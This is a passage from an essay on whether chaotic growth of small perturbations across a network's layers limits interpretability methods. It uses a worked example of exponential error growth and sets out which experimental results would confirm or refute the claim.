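The researcher gives none of the methods access to the state after the push, because a method that resets to the true state would no longer be predicting it. The researcher also limits the size of each method's description, so that none can outperform the others by copying the network.

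Measuring the error at a single depth can't separate its initial size from its growth rate. Suppose one method starts with an error of 1% that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.05 per layer, and another starts with 0.1% that grows at 0.2. After 16 layers their errors are similar, at 2.2% and 2.5%, but after 32 layers they are 5% and 60%. Plotting the logarithm of the error against the number of layers distinguishes the two cases, because the slope of the line is the growth rate and the intercept is the logarithm of the initial error.

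### Which results would count

The claim that no method can work would be false for a given model if one short description predicted the relevant behaviour on new prompts well beyond the horizon calculated from the growth rate. It would also be false if measurements through all the layers of a large model showed that, even in the worst case, a realistic error grew too little relative to the state to become serious.

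If very different methods all converged on the same growth rate, and that rate matched the network's exponent, this would be evidence against the view that the limit lies in the methods. The evidence would be stronger if better descriptions gained only a fixed number of layers, and if lowering the exponent extended their range by the predicted amount. This still would not be proof, because someone could invent a method that does better. Only a theorem that meets the four requirements could rule out such a method.

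Many results would not settle whether chaos limits interpretability. Another steering vector could fail for any of several reasons, and another positive Lyapunov exponent would not show whether the growth of small perturbations affects anything an interpreter wants to know. An interpretability method's success would not settle it either if the method reset to the network's true state at every layer, or if its description was as complicated as the network.
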